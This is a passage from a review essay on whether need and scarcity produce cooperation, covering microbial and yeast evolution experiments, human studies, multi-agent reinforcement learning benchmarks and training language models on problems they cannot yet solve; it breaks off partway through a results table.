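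The *Salmonella* kept helping the *E. coli* only under two conditions. The *Salmonella* had to be feeding on the *E. coli*'s waste, so that they benefited from feeding the *E. coli*. The bacteria also had to grow on a surface where neighbours stay put. There, a cell that releases methionine feeds the *E. coli* beside it and gets much of the extra waste in return. In a mixed liquid, the waste reaches every *Salmonella* cell equally, so a cell that releases no methionine gets the same food without giving any up. When Harcombe removed either condition, the help disappeared.

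*Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes another experiment, using communities of yeast in which some strains released a nutrient their partners needed and others, the cheats, only consumed. Cooperators became more common on an undisturbed surface, but cheats again did better when the experimenters mixed the community daily or grew it in liquid. Preussger, Giri and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Fitness Feedbacks Promote the Evolution*, found that costly mutual help could nevertheless evolve in liquid when the bacteria formed clumps. Within the clumps, helpers benefited from the partners they helped, and cells that did not help were less fit.

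Cooperation can be slow to evolve even when organisms need each other. Douglas and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis*, put ordinary *Salmonella* in the environment that favours methionine release. A cell that released methionine arose only once, after a long wait, and it was a poor helper. Bacteria normally limit how much methionine they make because making it takes a lot of energy, and a single mutation may not be enough to overcome those limits.

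Douglas and colleagues then selected *Salmonella* first for resistance to ethionine, a toxic substance that resembles methionine, and only afterwards for cooperation. Good helpers now appeared quickly, because the resistance mutations had already made the cells' methionine pathway more active. Adapting to a toxin that had nothing to do with a partner had brought the cells much closer to helping one.

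### Yeast that stayed together

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) selected ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast for size. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. After a week they replaced the wait with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters had a 34% fitness advantage over single cells under this selection and seemed to have a 10% disadvantage without it, though the evidence for the disadvantage was weaker.

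*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the clusters to the loss of one gene, after which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. The clusters therefore formed without separate cells joining together. This can happen within seven days. Each new cluster grows from a single cell at its base, so nearly all its cells are genetically identical. The cells therefore have little to gain by competing, and the cluster needs no special defence against cheats.

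The cells then began to divide the work. As the clusters grew larger, more of their cells died early, up to about 2%. The dead cells left no descendants, but they acted as weak points where a branch could break off, so their identical relatives could form more and smaller offspring clusters. Inducing cell death in an earlier strain also made its offspring smaller relative to the parent, which suggests that the deaths helped cause the change.

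Ratcliff and colleagues also moved clusters through 35 transfers without selecting for sinking, and found no takeover by single cells. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports an experiment with a different yeast species, in which clusters appeared in all ten populations by the tenth round. These clusters could also stick to one another, which made them sink faster but let fast-growing single cells free-ride by sinking with them, and both types persisted.

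Groups that form by sticking together can still improve a great deal. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with yeast whose cells clump as they sink, over 24 weeks of the same selection for sinking speed. The clumping yeast increased its speed 12-fold and the snowflake yeast 1.3-fold. However, a group that sinks fast can't necessarily keep cheats out.

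### How groups become organisms

Members are most fully joined to a larger structure when they can no longer reproduce apart from it. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry describe such events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). For example, cells formed multicellular bodies, and some insects formed colonies with a queen and sterile workers. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), such a transition requires that the members depend on one another to reproduce and that conflict among them be negligible.

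Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows what hardship can do here. Suppose an animal can either help a relative raise B extra young or raise C young of its own. Selection favours helping if

r_h B > r_o C,

where r_h is the helper's genetic relatedness to the young it would help raise and r_o is its relatedness to its own young. Hardship lowers C. If an animal cannot raise any young alone, C is 0, and helping even a distant relative is better than not helping. This is the same effect as removing the solo payoff from the stag hunt.

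But an animal that helps may still have interests that conflict with the group's. If its mother has one mate for life, the animal is as closely related to her young as to its own (r_h = r_o = ½). It then helps whenever B exceeds C, which is also when helping produces more young overall. If each of the mother's young has a different father, r_h is only ¼. With B = 3 and C = 2, helping would produce one more offspring in total, but the animal passes on more of its genes by breeding. A larger B would make helping the better choice for the animal, but the conflict would return wherever B was smaller. West and colleagues therefore argue that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot by itself make up for low relatedness in a major transition.

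Permanent multicellular life has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, and colonies with permanently sterile workers only where offspring stay to help a parent that reproduces asexually or has one mate for life. Slime moulds come closer to the idea that hardship creates groups. Their cells can live alone for many generations and gather into one body only in certain harsh conditions, which helps them spread to new places. But cells from different lineages may join, selection favours some cells that cheat, and the groups have remained temporary.

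Some groups maintain cooperation through policing, in which members suppress one another's cheating. Honeybee workers, for example, destroy eggs laid by other workers so efficiently that a worker has little to gain by laying. West and colleagues treat this as an important exception. They think policing played a limited part in most transitions within a species, because groups of close relatives had little cheating to suppress.

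Enforcement matters more between unrelated partners than between relatives. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Both arrangements sustain cooperation without kinship, but the hosts can live without the bacteria, and neither pair has become a single organism. Other unrelated partners have merged. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the example of the complex cell, which arose when one cell engulfed another. If a host passes such a partner only to its own offspring, the partner can spread only if the host reproduces.

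Mutual dependence tends to develop late, when members have specialised so far that they lose other abilities. In the higher termites, queens cannot raise young without workers, and the workers cannot reproduce. This dependence makes leaving impossible, but it doesn't explain why the animals first came together. West and colleagues call many of their ideas tentative, but they still consider some practical benefit from cooperation essential. Hardship can make cooperation beneficial, but something else has to align the members' interests.

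### People who need one another

The best-known argument that hardship came before cooperation in humans is the interdependence hypothesis, which Tomasello and colleagues (2012) present in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. They propose that early humans could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage together. Each person then had a reason to keep good partners alive, and people who took more than their share risked having no partner next time. Later, competition between groups extended these habits to whole societies, with shared norms and institutions. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which young children shared food more equally after working together for it, while chimpanzees did not.

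The primatologist Christophe Boesch has disputed this contrast between the species. He reported that wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast take different roles when hunting monkeys and share the meat with those who took part. He also objected to judging the species by captive animals. The experiments cannot show the order of events either, because they compare living children with living apes. Even if the hypothesis is right, it relies on people being able to choose partners and avoid cheats, and a food shortage does not give them that ability.

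Human groups have not merged the way cells did. West and colleagues say that humans have not made a major transition, because people can reproduce outside a particular group and conflict within groups is common. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* leaves open whether a social, cultural or technological transition has happened or is under way.

The most direct experiment on people is Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave study. In 1954 he and his colleagues brought 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. Bringing them together for meals and films did not end the hostility. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, including a blocked water supply, a film that neither could afford and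 a truck that needed pulling. Hostility fell over a series of these tasks, though not after the first one, and some boys made friends in the other group.

Later critics have questioned the study's design and conduct. It had no comparison pair of groups that spent the same days without joint problems, so time or the end of the tournament may explain part of the change. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes how staff helped to stir up the conflict, and how Sherif had abandoned an earlier attempt in 1953 when the boys did not turn on one another as planned. The boys did not know that they were in an experiment. The study is therefore suggestive at best. The boys also already knew how to work in a team, so the joint problems may have changed whom they would work with but did not have to teach them how to cooperate.

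### What carries over to training by reward

The difference between the yeast and the *Salmonella* applies most directly to AI agents. Losing one gene made yeast form clusters that immediately sank faster, while *Salmonella* usually failed to evolve a way to help until another kind of selection had prepared it. Agents in training also have to discover how to help, and the ethionine experiment suggests training them first on a task that makes the needed behaviour more likely, even if that task involves no partner. For example, an agent might learn to write clear summaries of its work before training on a search that it has to share.

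Ratcliff and colleagues kept whatever yeast reached the bottom of the tube, however slowly it sank, so some yeast was selected in every round. When AI agents are trained with an all-or-nothing reward, learning can stall because they get nothing for partial progress. Microbes also explore on a scale that AI training rarely matches. Each yeast population held about a billion cells, and the experimenters lost nothing by discarding most of them.

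Relatedness carries over to AI agents only in part, because a designer can align agents' interests more easily than evolution can. A shared reward does so immediately, without kinship, but it also benefits free riders, much as the mixed liquid fed Harcombe's cheats. Cheating bacteria multiply and displace the helpers, but an idle agent replaces its teammates only if the developer copies the highest scorers. If all the agents share one set of parameters, an update based on one agent's experience changes them all, so they are more like the cells of a snowflake cluster. Agents from rival companies are more like unrelated species and would need something like the legume's selective rewards.

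Some evolved cooperation is also harder to undo than a trained habit. The snowflake yeast kept its clusters for 35 transfers after selection for sinking stopped, perhaps because restoring a lost gene is difficult. Termite workers cannot go back to breeding. An AI agent's parameters can still change, so later training on tasks it can do alone may weaken what it learned in a group.

The bird studies suggest training agents to cooperate first on tasks where a failed attempt does little harm, and later on tasks that no single agent can solve. This is only an analogy, since kinship gave birds in mild climates a reason to help, and a designer would have to give agents a different one. Language models have already been trained on text about how people work together, so they resemble Sherif's boys more than yeast. Tasks beyond one agent might mainly lead them to use an existing ability more often.

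## Simulated worlds where one agent is not enough

A researcher who builds a simulated world can change one rule, keep the others and train new agents under each version, which is impossible with the evolution of starlings. If agents cooperate more under one rule in several runs, the rule caused the difference. Most of these worlds are grids on which small neural networks start from random behaviour. The networks have no information about how people work together, so they have to learn to cooperate by trial and error.

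### Food that one agent cannot lift

In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food items. Every agent and item has a level. A group of agents collects an item if they all stand next to it, try to lift it at the same step, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. A level-2 agent can lift a level-2 item alone, but needs a partner of level 1 or higher to lift a level-3 item. In the cooperative-only version, every item requires all the agents on the grid, so an agent working alone collects nothing.

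Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) tested nine learning methods on this game in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. The agents are rewarded only for collecting food, and they share the reward, which totals 1 if they clear the board. A failed attempt loses only time. This matches the version of the stag hunt with no reward for working alone and no penalty for trying, where learners should in theory cooperate most easily.

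The results fit the theory well when two agents had to collect two food items on an 8-by-8 board. Six methods, three of them independent learners, reached the full return of 1.00, and a seventh reached 0.96. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that an agent can do well in most foraging tasks by walking to food and trying to lift it until it is gone. If both agents do this at the same item, they will collect it, although neither has learned much about working with a partner.

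The two weakest methods were MADDPG, with a return of 0.46, and COMA, with 0.61. COMA addresses the credit assignment problem directly by comparing the estimated value of what the agents did with the value expected if one of them had acted differently. These comparisons varied so much that they gave a poor signal. When agents could see only two squares in each direction, five methods still reached 1.00, but COMA fell to 0.45 and two versions of PPO, a policy-gradient method, fell to 0.78 and 0.85.

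With three or more agents in the cooperative-only version, Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any method to learn. They blame the number of agents that have to coordinate before any of them earns a reward. By a rough calculation, two agents choosing randomly among the game's six actions on the same board would lift an item about once in 110 episodes of 50 steps. Three agents, all needed for each item, would do so about once in 20,000. The benchmark gave some methods 20 million steps of training, or 400,000 episodes of this length, in which three random agents would succeed about 20 times. Other methods, which reuse old experience, got a tenth as many steps, enough for about two successes.

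Later work tested newer methods on harder boards. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods on seven foraging tasks. On an 8-by-8 board with three agents, the best method averaged 0.98 and six methods scored zero. One method, QMIX, scored 0.94 on this board but zero on a 9-by-9 board. On an 11-by-11 board, QMIX scored 0.08 and the other ten methods scored zero. These tasks may include items that fewer than three agents can lift, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier failure.

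Learning was uneven across runs, which the averages don't show. On the 9 by 9 board, a method called QPLEX averaged 0.60, with a spread of 0.49 over five runs. Those figures would fit three runs that solved the task and two that never collected anything. In tasks like this, whether a run learns or stalls may depend on an early lucky success.

One remedy for stalled learning is to reward agents for exploring. Most of the exploration methods that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested did badly, even on tasks with rare rewards, which should have suited them. Two of the methods use estimates of future reward to choose what to explore, and these estimates are uninformative when agents have hardly ever received a reward. Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, report better results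 with an approach in which each agent learns to infer what its partners can see and gets an extra reward when its own picture of the situation is new. Agents can learn from this extra reward before their first joint success.

A designer can also reward steps towards the joint solution. In the foraging game used in *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025), the team receives 0.33 each time an agent first reaches the food and another 1 when the agents collect it together. An agent can earn the smaller reward alone, but it does so by going where its partner needs it, so the reward doesn't draw it away from cooperating. Agents trained this way reached the maximum return, though without a comparison it is unclear how much the partial reward helped.

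Penalties for failed attempts have the opposite effect. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested this in a game from Claus and Boutilier in which two agents each choose among three actions. Two of the actions give a reward of 10 if the agents choose different ones and a penalty if they choose the same one. The third is safe and gives a reward of 2 if both choose it. Over 25 rounds, the best possible total is 250, and always choosing the safe action together gives 50. With no penalty, all nine methods reached 250 or very nearly. At every penalty tested of 25 or more, all nine ended at about 50 when the agents shared one set of network parameters. This is relative overgeneralisation, and penalties much smaller than 25 can lead to it. Against a partner that chooses at random, the safe action has the higher average reward once the penalty exceeds 8.

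### Hunting alone or in a pack

In cooperative-only foraging, an agent cannot succeed alone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Wolfpack, a game that allows solo hunting and varies how much more agents gain by hunting together. Two wolves chase a prey, and either can catch it. When one does, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger when both wolves are nearby, on the premise that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers.

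The researchers trained pairs of wolves under different bonuses and capture radiuses. On average, more wolves were present at a capture when the bonus or the radius was larger. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. Some found each other first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Waiting is good evidence of learned cooperation, because the wolf gives up an immediate reward. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret, because partners who merely happen to be close are more likely to fall within a larger radius and be counted as present.

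Hunting alone was easier to learn than hunting together, because a lone wolf can ignore its partner. Wolves cooperated more when they had larger neural networks or learned from a larger store of past experience. This suggests that some wolves hunted alone, even when the bonus made cooperation worthwhile, because they had not learned how to cooperate. A designer whose agents work alone might therefore need to give them more capacity or practice before raising the bonus.

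The same paper describes a second game, Gathering, in which scarcity made agents more hostile. Two agents collect apples that grow back. Each can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a time. Firing earns no direct reward. When apples were plentiful, agents mostly left each other alone. When apples grew back slowly, or when a hit agent stayed away for longer, they learned to fire often, because an agent without a rival gets all the apples. Agents with larger networks fired more, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

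Agents in both games could get food alone, but a partner raised an agent's reward in Wolfpack and lowered it in Gathering. Making food scarce therefore does not by itself create a task that one agent cannot do alone. If agents cannot get more by working together, scarcity gives them a reason to remove one another.

### Scarcity and the best amount of pressure

Researchers have since used much larger simulations to study the effects of scarcity without any designed reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let populations of more than 60,000 agents evolve on grids of over a million squares. The world is much like the one the Kempner Institute describes, where better gatherers leave more offspring. Each agent needs water, energy and biomass (the material from which it makes offspring), and dies if it runs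 short.

In one set of runs, the agents lived where sea met land. Some wandered ashore, could not find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass behind. Over time most of the biomass ended up on land, where the survivors could not use it. In one run without a compass, the population died out after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass usually adapted. On the beach map, they learned to walk inland, eat and return to the water in every run on grids of 256 by 256 or larger. On a map with a lake in the middle, where no single direction always leads back to water, populations adapted in two of four runs and died out in the other two.

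Bejjani and colleagues report foraging and predation but no cooperation. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones and killed with about three quarters of their attacks. The lack of cooperation is unsurprising because the world offered almost no way to cooperate. Agents could attack, eat, move, rest and reproduce, but could not hand over food or send a message. Each reproduced alone, and no resource needed two agents to collect it. Under severe pressure these populations adapted individually or died, which is weak evidence about what they would have done if they had had more ways to cooperate.

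Agents built on language models can try more kinds of behaviour. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on a 9-by-9 grid. Each turn, an agent could gather food, move, attack, rest, train a skill or offer another agent a trade. It also used up food each turn, and died when it ran out. The Yerkes-Dodson curve comes from psychology and describes performance as best under moderate stress. Pasichnyk claims that cooperation follows the same curve, with agents trading most when they use up food at a moderate rate.

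The claim rests mainly on six runs that differed only in upkeep. The table shows five of them, and the sixth, which repeated the lowest upkeep, had 12 trades. The fourth column shows completed trades divided by the total number of actions.

| Food paid per turn | Turns before the game ended | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks | Survivors out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 | 3 |
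| 4 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 | 1 |

The fall after the peak happens partly because agents die and can no longer trade. At an upkeep of 7 the game lasted only 20 turns, but agents completed 0.40 trades per turn in that time, not far below the 0.48 at an upkeep of 5. These harshest conditions did not make the agents less willing to trade. They spent 9.5% of their actions on trade offers, the largest share at any upkeep level, compared with 8.4% at the peak, but fewer of the offers succeeded.

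The peak is a single run. Two earlier runs with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sources had 37 and 4 trades, although they used an earlier version of the game and one was shorter. The run with 37 trades exceeds the supposed peak, and the gap between the two runs is larger than the effect Pasichnyk reports. A broader series of 13 runs had between 0 and 6 trades each, with the most at an upkeep of 4, but the amount of available food also changed. Pasichnyk acknowledges that he cannot test whether the pattern is real because he has only one run for most upkeep levels.

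Counting trade as cooperation is also generous here, because agents could gather all the food they needed alone. Upkeep made survival harder without making agents depend on one another. Trade peaked at an upkeep of 5, but attacks also reached their largest share of actions at that level, 14.6%, and only two agents survived.

In another run, competition for mates replaced most of the threat of starvation, and the agents made no attacks. They could also send messages, and sent eight. But the grid was smaller and several other rules had changed, so the run does not show which change stopped the attacks.

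The model did not learn during these 22 runs, since its parameters stayed fixed and each game started from scratch. The study is a small preprint by one author using one model, and it describes how that model reacted to hunger. Training might produce a different curve. Agents that reliably gained by trading at an upkeep of 7 might learn to trade earlier and live longer.

The best amount of pressure to cooperate probably depends on the kind of pressure. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for hunting together increased cooperation, and the researchers do not report a point at which it became too large. Requiring more partners is riskier, since the foraging agents learned easily when the cooperative-only version required two agents but did not learn at all when it required three. Penalties for failed joint attempts did harm at every size tested. None of these studies raised the need for a partner in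 small steps while keeping everything else fixed, so they do not identify a best level. They support starting with few required partners and no penalty, then requiring more partners once agents succeed often enough to learn from their successes.

### Working with strangers

Foraging agents that learn to lift food together learn to do it with one particular partner. Researchers have studied what happens with a new partner mostly in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each soup.

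Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced this version in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In one of their five kitchens, Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks. One can reach only the onions and dishes, and the other only the pots and serving window. Neither can make a soup alone, so the first cook has to pass the onions and dishes over the counter.

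Carroll and colleagues trained agents by self-play, in which each agent learns alongside a copy of itself. These pairs cooked well together but did much worse with a program that imitated human players, because self-play gives an agent no practice with a partner that behaves differently. For example, if two copies have always passed onions at the left end of the counter, an agent may keep waiting there even when a new partner sensibly puts an onion at the right end. Agents trained with an imitation of human players did better with such programs, and generally with real people too.

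A kitchen that forces cooperation may make this problem more serious. In a kitchen where each cook can reach everything, an agent with an unhelpful partner can still make soup by itself. When a counter divides the kitchen so that neither cook can make soup alone, they may deliver nothing if they misunderstand each other. Removing the solo option helps agents discover cooperation during training, but it leaves them without a fallback when they meet a stranger.

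Later work tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners without recording human games. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with varied partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of them, so it had to cope with different habits and clumsy teammates. People scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by self-play, and preferred working with it. Practice with varied partners helped agents adjust to different partners, which the need for a partner alone had not taught them to do.

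Agents can fail to learn to cook even with a familiar partner. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their methods in three other Overcooked kitchens, where agents were rewarded only for finished orders. In a small room, three methods averaged at least 280 points. In a ring-shaped kitchen, all ten methods they tried there still scored at or near zero after 100 million training steps. One cook could make soup alone there, so needing a partner does not explain the failure. Agents have to complete a long sequence of actions before they get any reward, and they rarely do so by acting randomly. When agents fail to learn a joint task, a designer should therefore check whether a single agent could learn the same sequence with a partner that already knows its part.

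These worlds also leave out much of what cooperation requires elsewhere. A foraging agent chooses among six actions, and the designer has already decided what the items are, how many agents each one needs and when the job is done. A small network that has learned to lift food with a partner has had no practice at the skills agents need when they search for security flaws together, such as deciding how to divide the search, telling one another what they have found and judging whether another agent's report is right.

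## Training language models on problems they never solve

Language models can stall when trained on problems that are too hard for them, much as the agents in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen did. Most studies of this train a single model, so they offer only indirect evidence about cooperation, but they isolate what causes the stall and what ends it.

### Paths through a star-shaped graph

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model on graph puzzles. Each puzzle lists pairs of connected points, which together form a centre with several branches. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. It can reason in writing first, and it gets a reward of 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else. The hard version has ten branches of ten points each.

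Prakash and Buvanesh first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a close variant of GRPO with five attempts per puzzle. The model never found a correct path in the hard version, so every attempt earned a reward of 0 and learning stalled.

They then tried three methods that other researchers had designed for rare rewards. VinePPO scores each reasoning step by having the model continue several times from just before and just after it, then comparing how often the continuations succeed. Rewarding Progress does much the same, but a different policy, called the prover, writes the continuations. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its attempts. All three stayed at zero, although VinePPO and Rewarding Progress had about five times as long to train.

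VinePPO failed because when every continuation fails, the success rate is zero before and after each step, so no step looks better than any other. Rewarding Progress had the same problem until Prakash and Buvanesh gave it provers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard puzzles. At least about half of the steps then received a score, but the model often ended up repeating characters until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect this happened because the provers' reasoning was too unlike the model's own. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning put very large weights on failed attempts, which also led to repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the repetition but produced no successes.

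Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of some of these methods, so mistakes in the code might explain part of the failure. But all four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the hard puzzles by changing the training data. They mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points and went back to the plain GRPO variant. The model then reached around 85% accuracy on the hard puzzles. A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles reached around 65% on the hard ones, so much of the ability came from the easier puzzles. Once the model trained on the mix could solve some hard puzzles, it could also learn from the rewards it earned on them.

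### Easy tasks that teach the wrong habit

Other easy puzzles did not help. In one mixture, the easy graphs had two branches of five points. The model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which is enough for those graphs. In a hard graph with ten branches, this strategy should find the target only one time in five. But the model earned almost nothing on the hard puzzles, so it probably also made mistakes in following the longer branches.

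In another mixture, the easy graphs had five branches of only two points each. The target was directly connected to the centre, so the model could answer by looking up one pair in the list, without ever having to follow a wrong branch to its end and go back. In both mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and failed the hard half.

A five-by-five graph is small enough for the model to solve sometimes, but too big for either shortcut to work. To earn a reward reliably, the model has to follow branches to their ends, one after another. The same procedure works on the hard graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh think such skills shorten the search, because the model no longer has to find a long correct answer word by word.

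It is often hard to predict which easy tasks will teach the right procedure. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on an equal mix of puzzles on all four kinds of graph, it learned to solve all of them. The unhelpful puzzles therefore did no lasting harm as long as the five-by-five puzzles were included. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, though their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

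In mathematics, easy problems have helped less. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones that it could already solve about 30% of the time. It improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below a model trained on the hard problems alone. The result was worse still when the easier problems were ones it could solve about 60% of the time. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training tends to keep improving performance on problems that already earn reward while progress on the others stalls. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, a related easy problem slowed learning of the hard problem less than an unrelated one did, but the model still learned the hard problem faster on its own.

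The two studies are easier to reconcile if the results depend on whether the easy and hard tasks share a procedure. One procedure solves star graphs of every size, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone also led the model to solve about 6% of them, so it could make some progress without the easy ones. *HDPO* (2026) explains that when every attempt at a problem fails, the model can improve on it only indirectly, through what it learns from nearby problems.

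### Partial credit and a sudden rise

If a task can be scored in parts, a designer has another way to get a model learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

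Each program had to pass a set of tests. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, training stagnated. When they rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the reward rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with almost no program passing every test. Training on partial credit can stall like this because a wrong program often earns some credit. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which acceptance is the right answer.

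Sun and colleagues first trained the model with partial credit, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, meaning a sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

The success rate during the plateau was slightly above zero. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts, so a success rate of half a percent would give about four successful programs per step. That is too few to see on a graph of average performance, but the model can learn from each one. The warm-up seems to have taken the model from never solving the task to solving it very rarely. A designer who watched only the average might have stopped training during those 450 steps.

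Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau. Showing the model its earlier successful solutions made it start improving sooner, though it then took longer to reach its best performance. Telling it which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made it start improving sooner, but made training less stable.

They also replaced the warm-up with a curriculum, a sequence of easier tasks leading to the hard one. After some basic puzzles, one version used puzzles about matching patterns and the other used puzzles about reading the tape as a number. The two sets were about equally difficult but, as with the star graphs, being easier was not enough for a task to help. Only the pattern puzzles led to success on the target family, which is also about patterns.

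Partial credit did not always work either. On a harder family of puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

### What unsolved problems cost

In ordinary training, problems that a model never solves are mixed with ones it can solve. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of the problems gave no signal in their training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a trainer has to sample about 1.5 times as many problems as the batch holds to fill it with useful ones.

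They also compared two versions of GRPO at several points during training. At each point, they recorded each version's share of problems with no correct attempt, and its test score divided by the better of the two versions' scores. The correlation between these measures was −0.86, so a larger share of unsolved problems was strongly associated with a lower relative score.

This comparison does not establish the cause. Unsolved problems may slow learning by wasting attempts, but a weaker model will also leave more problems unsolved, whatever made it weaker. Since the comparison involved only two versions, any other difference between them could have affected both numbers. Successive measurements from one training run also resemble one another, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of measurements from separate runs.

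Zhang, Han and colleagues' own method comes closer to a test. It makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, it makes two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the proportion of problems with at least one correct attempt by 26%. Together with other changes, including discarding many of the failed attempts, it cut the computation needed for training by almost half and gave equal or slightly better accuracy. These results are better evidence that unsolved problems waste computing power than that they greatly lower a model's final accuracy.

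### Keeping tasks within reach

The learning signal is largest near a success rate of 50% because GRPO trains the model on the contrast between successes and failures. With eight successes in 16 attempts, every attempt gets an advantage of +1 or −1, whereas with one success the advantages average about 0.48 in absolute value.

Very hard tasks also seldom produce a useful group of attempts, meaning one that contains both a success and a failure. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when success is rare, the chance of getting such a group is roughly the number of attempts in it times the success rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will therefore get a useful group of 16 only about 1.6% of the time.

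Some trainers respond by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Hübotter and colleagues selected tasks that they estimated a model would solve 20% to 60% of the time, and updated the estimates as it learned. This improved the mathematics scores of a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters. They think selecting tasks this way helps mainly when the available tasks are badly matched to the model.

A model may gain more from its first success on a hard problem than from its hundredth on a moderate one, even if the moderate problem gives a larger signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives harder problems more weight, and in its experiments the model solved a larger share of the training problems at least once than it did with GRPO. A problem still contributes nothing to training if every attempt at it fails.

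Hints can help a model solve such a problem. Qu and colleagues gave their model the opening of a human-written solution and let it finish. They trained it on the hard problems both with and without these openings, and it became better at solving them without help. It solved about 13% more of the hard problems within eight attempts than models trained on the mixtures of easy and hard problems. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints, penalises those that give away the answer, and uses hints only when every attempt has failed.

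If a hint is so strong that every attempt succeeds, there is again no contrast between successes and failures, and the model may learn to follow the hint without learning to solve the problem. Hints can also go out of date. In AutoScaffold, a teacher model reads the student's attempts and keeps revising its advice, and the student is then tested without it. This raised success on simulated household tasks by 7.2 percentage points over ordinary training. Unsuitable advice can be worse than none: training with a fixed set of published advice left success 8.1 points below ordinary training.

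### Learning from failed attempts

Several methods from 2026 try to use failed attempts. *R³L* (2026) has the model reflect on what went wrong and retry, which sometimes produces a success it can learn from. Guo and colleagues use the known answer to revise the model's reasoning. They take the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjust its numerical representation to make the correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending, which they keep only if its answer is correct.

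This produced at least one correct attempt by a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40% of the problems where ordinary sampling had found none. Guo and colleagues then trained the model on 6,580 problems it had failed in all 32 attempts. The share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts, averaged over four mathematics tests, changed as follows.

| Training | Solved within 32 attempts | Training time |
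|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – |
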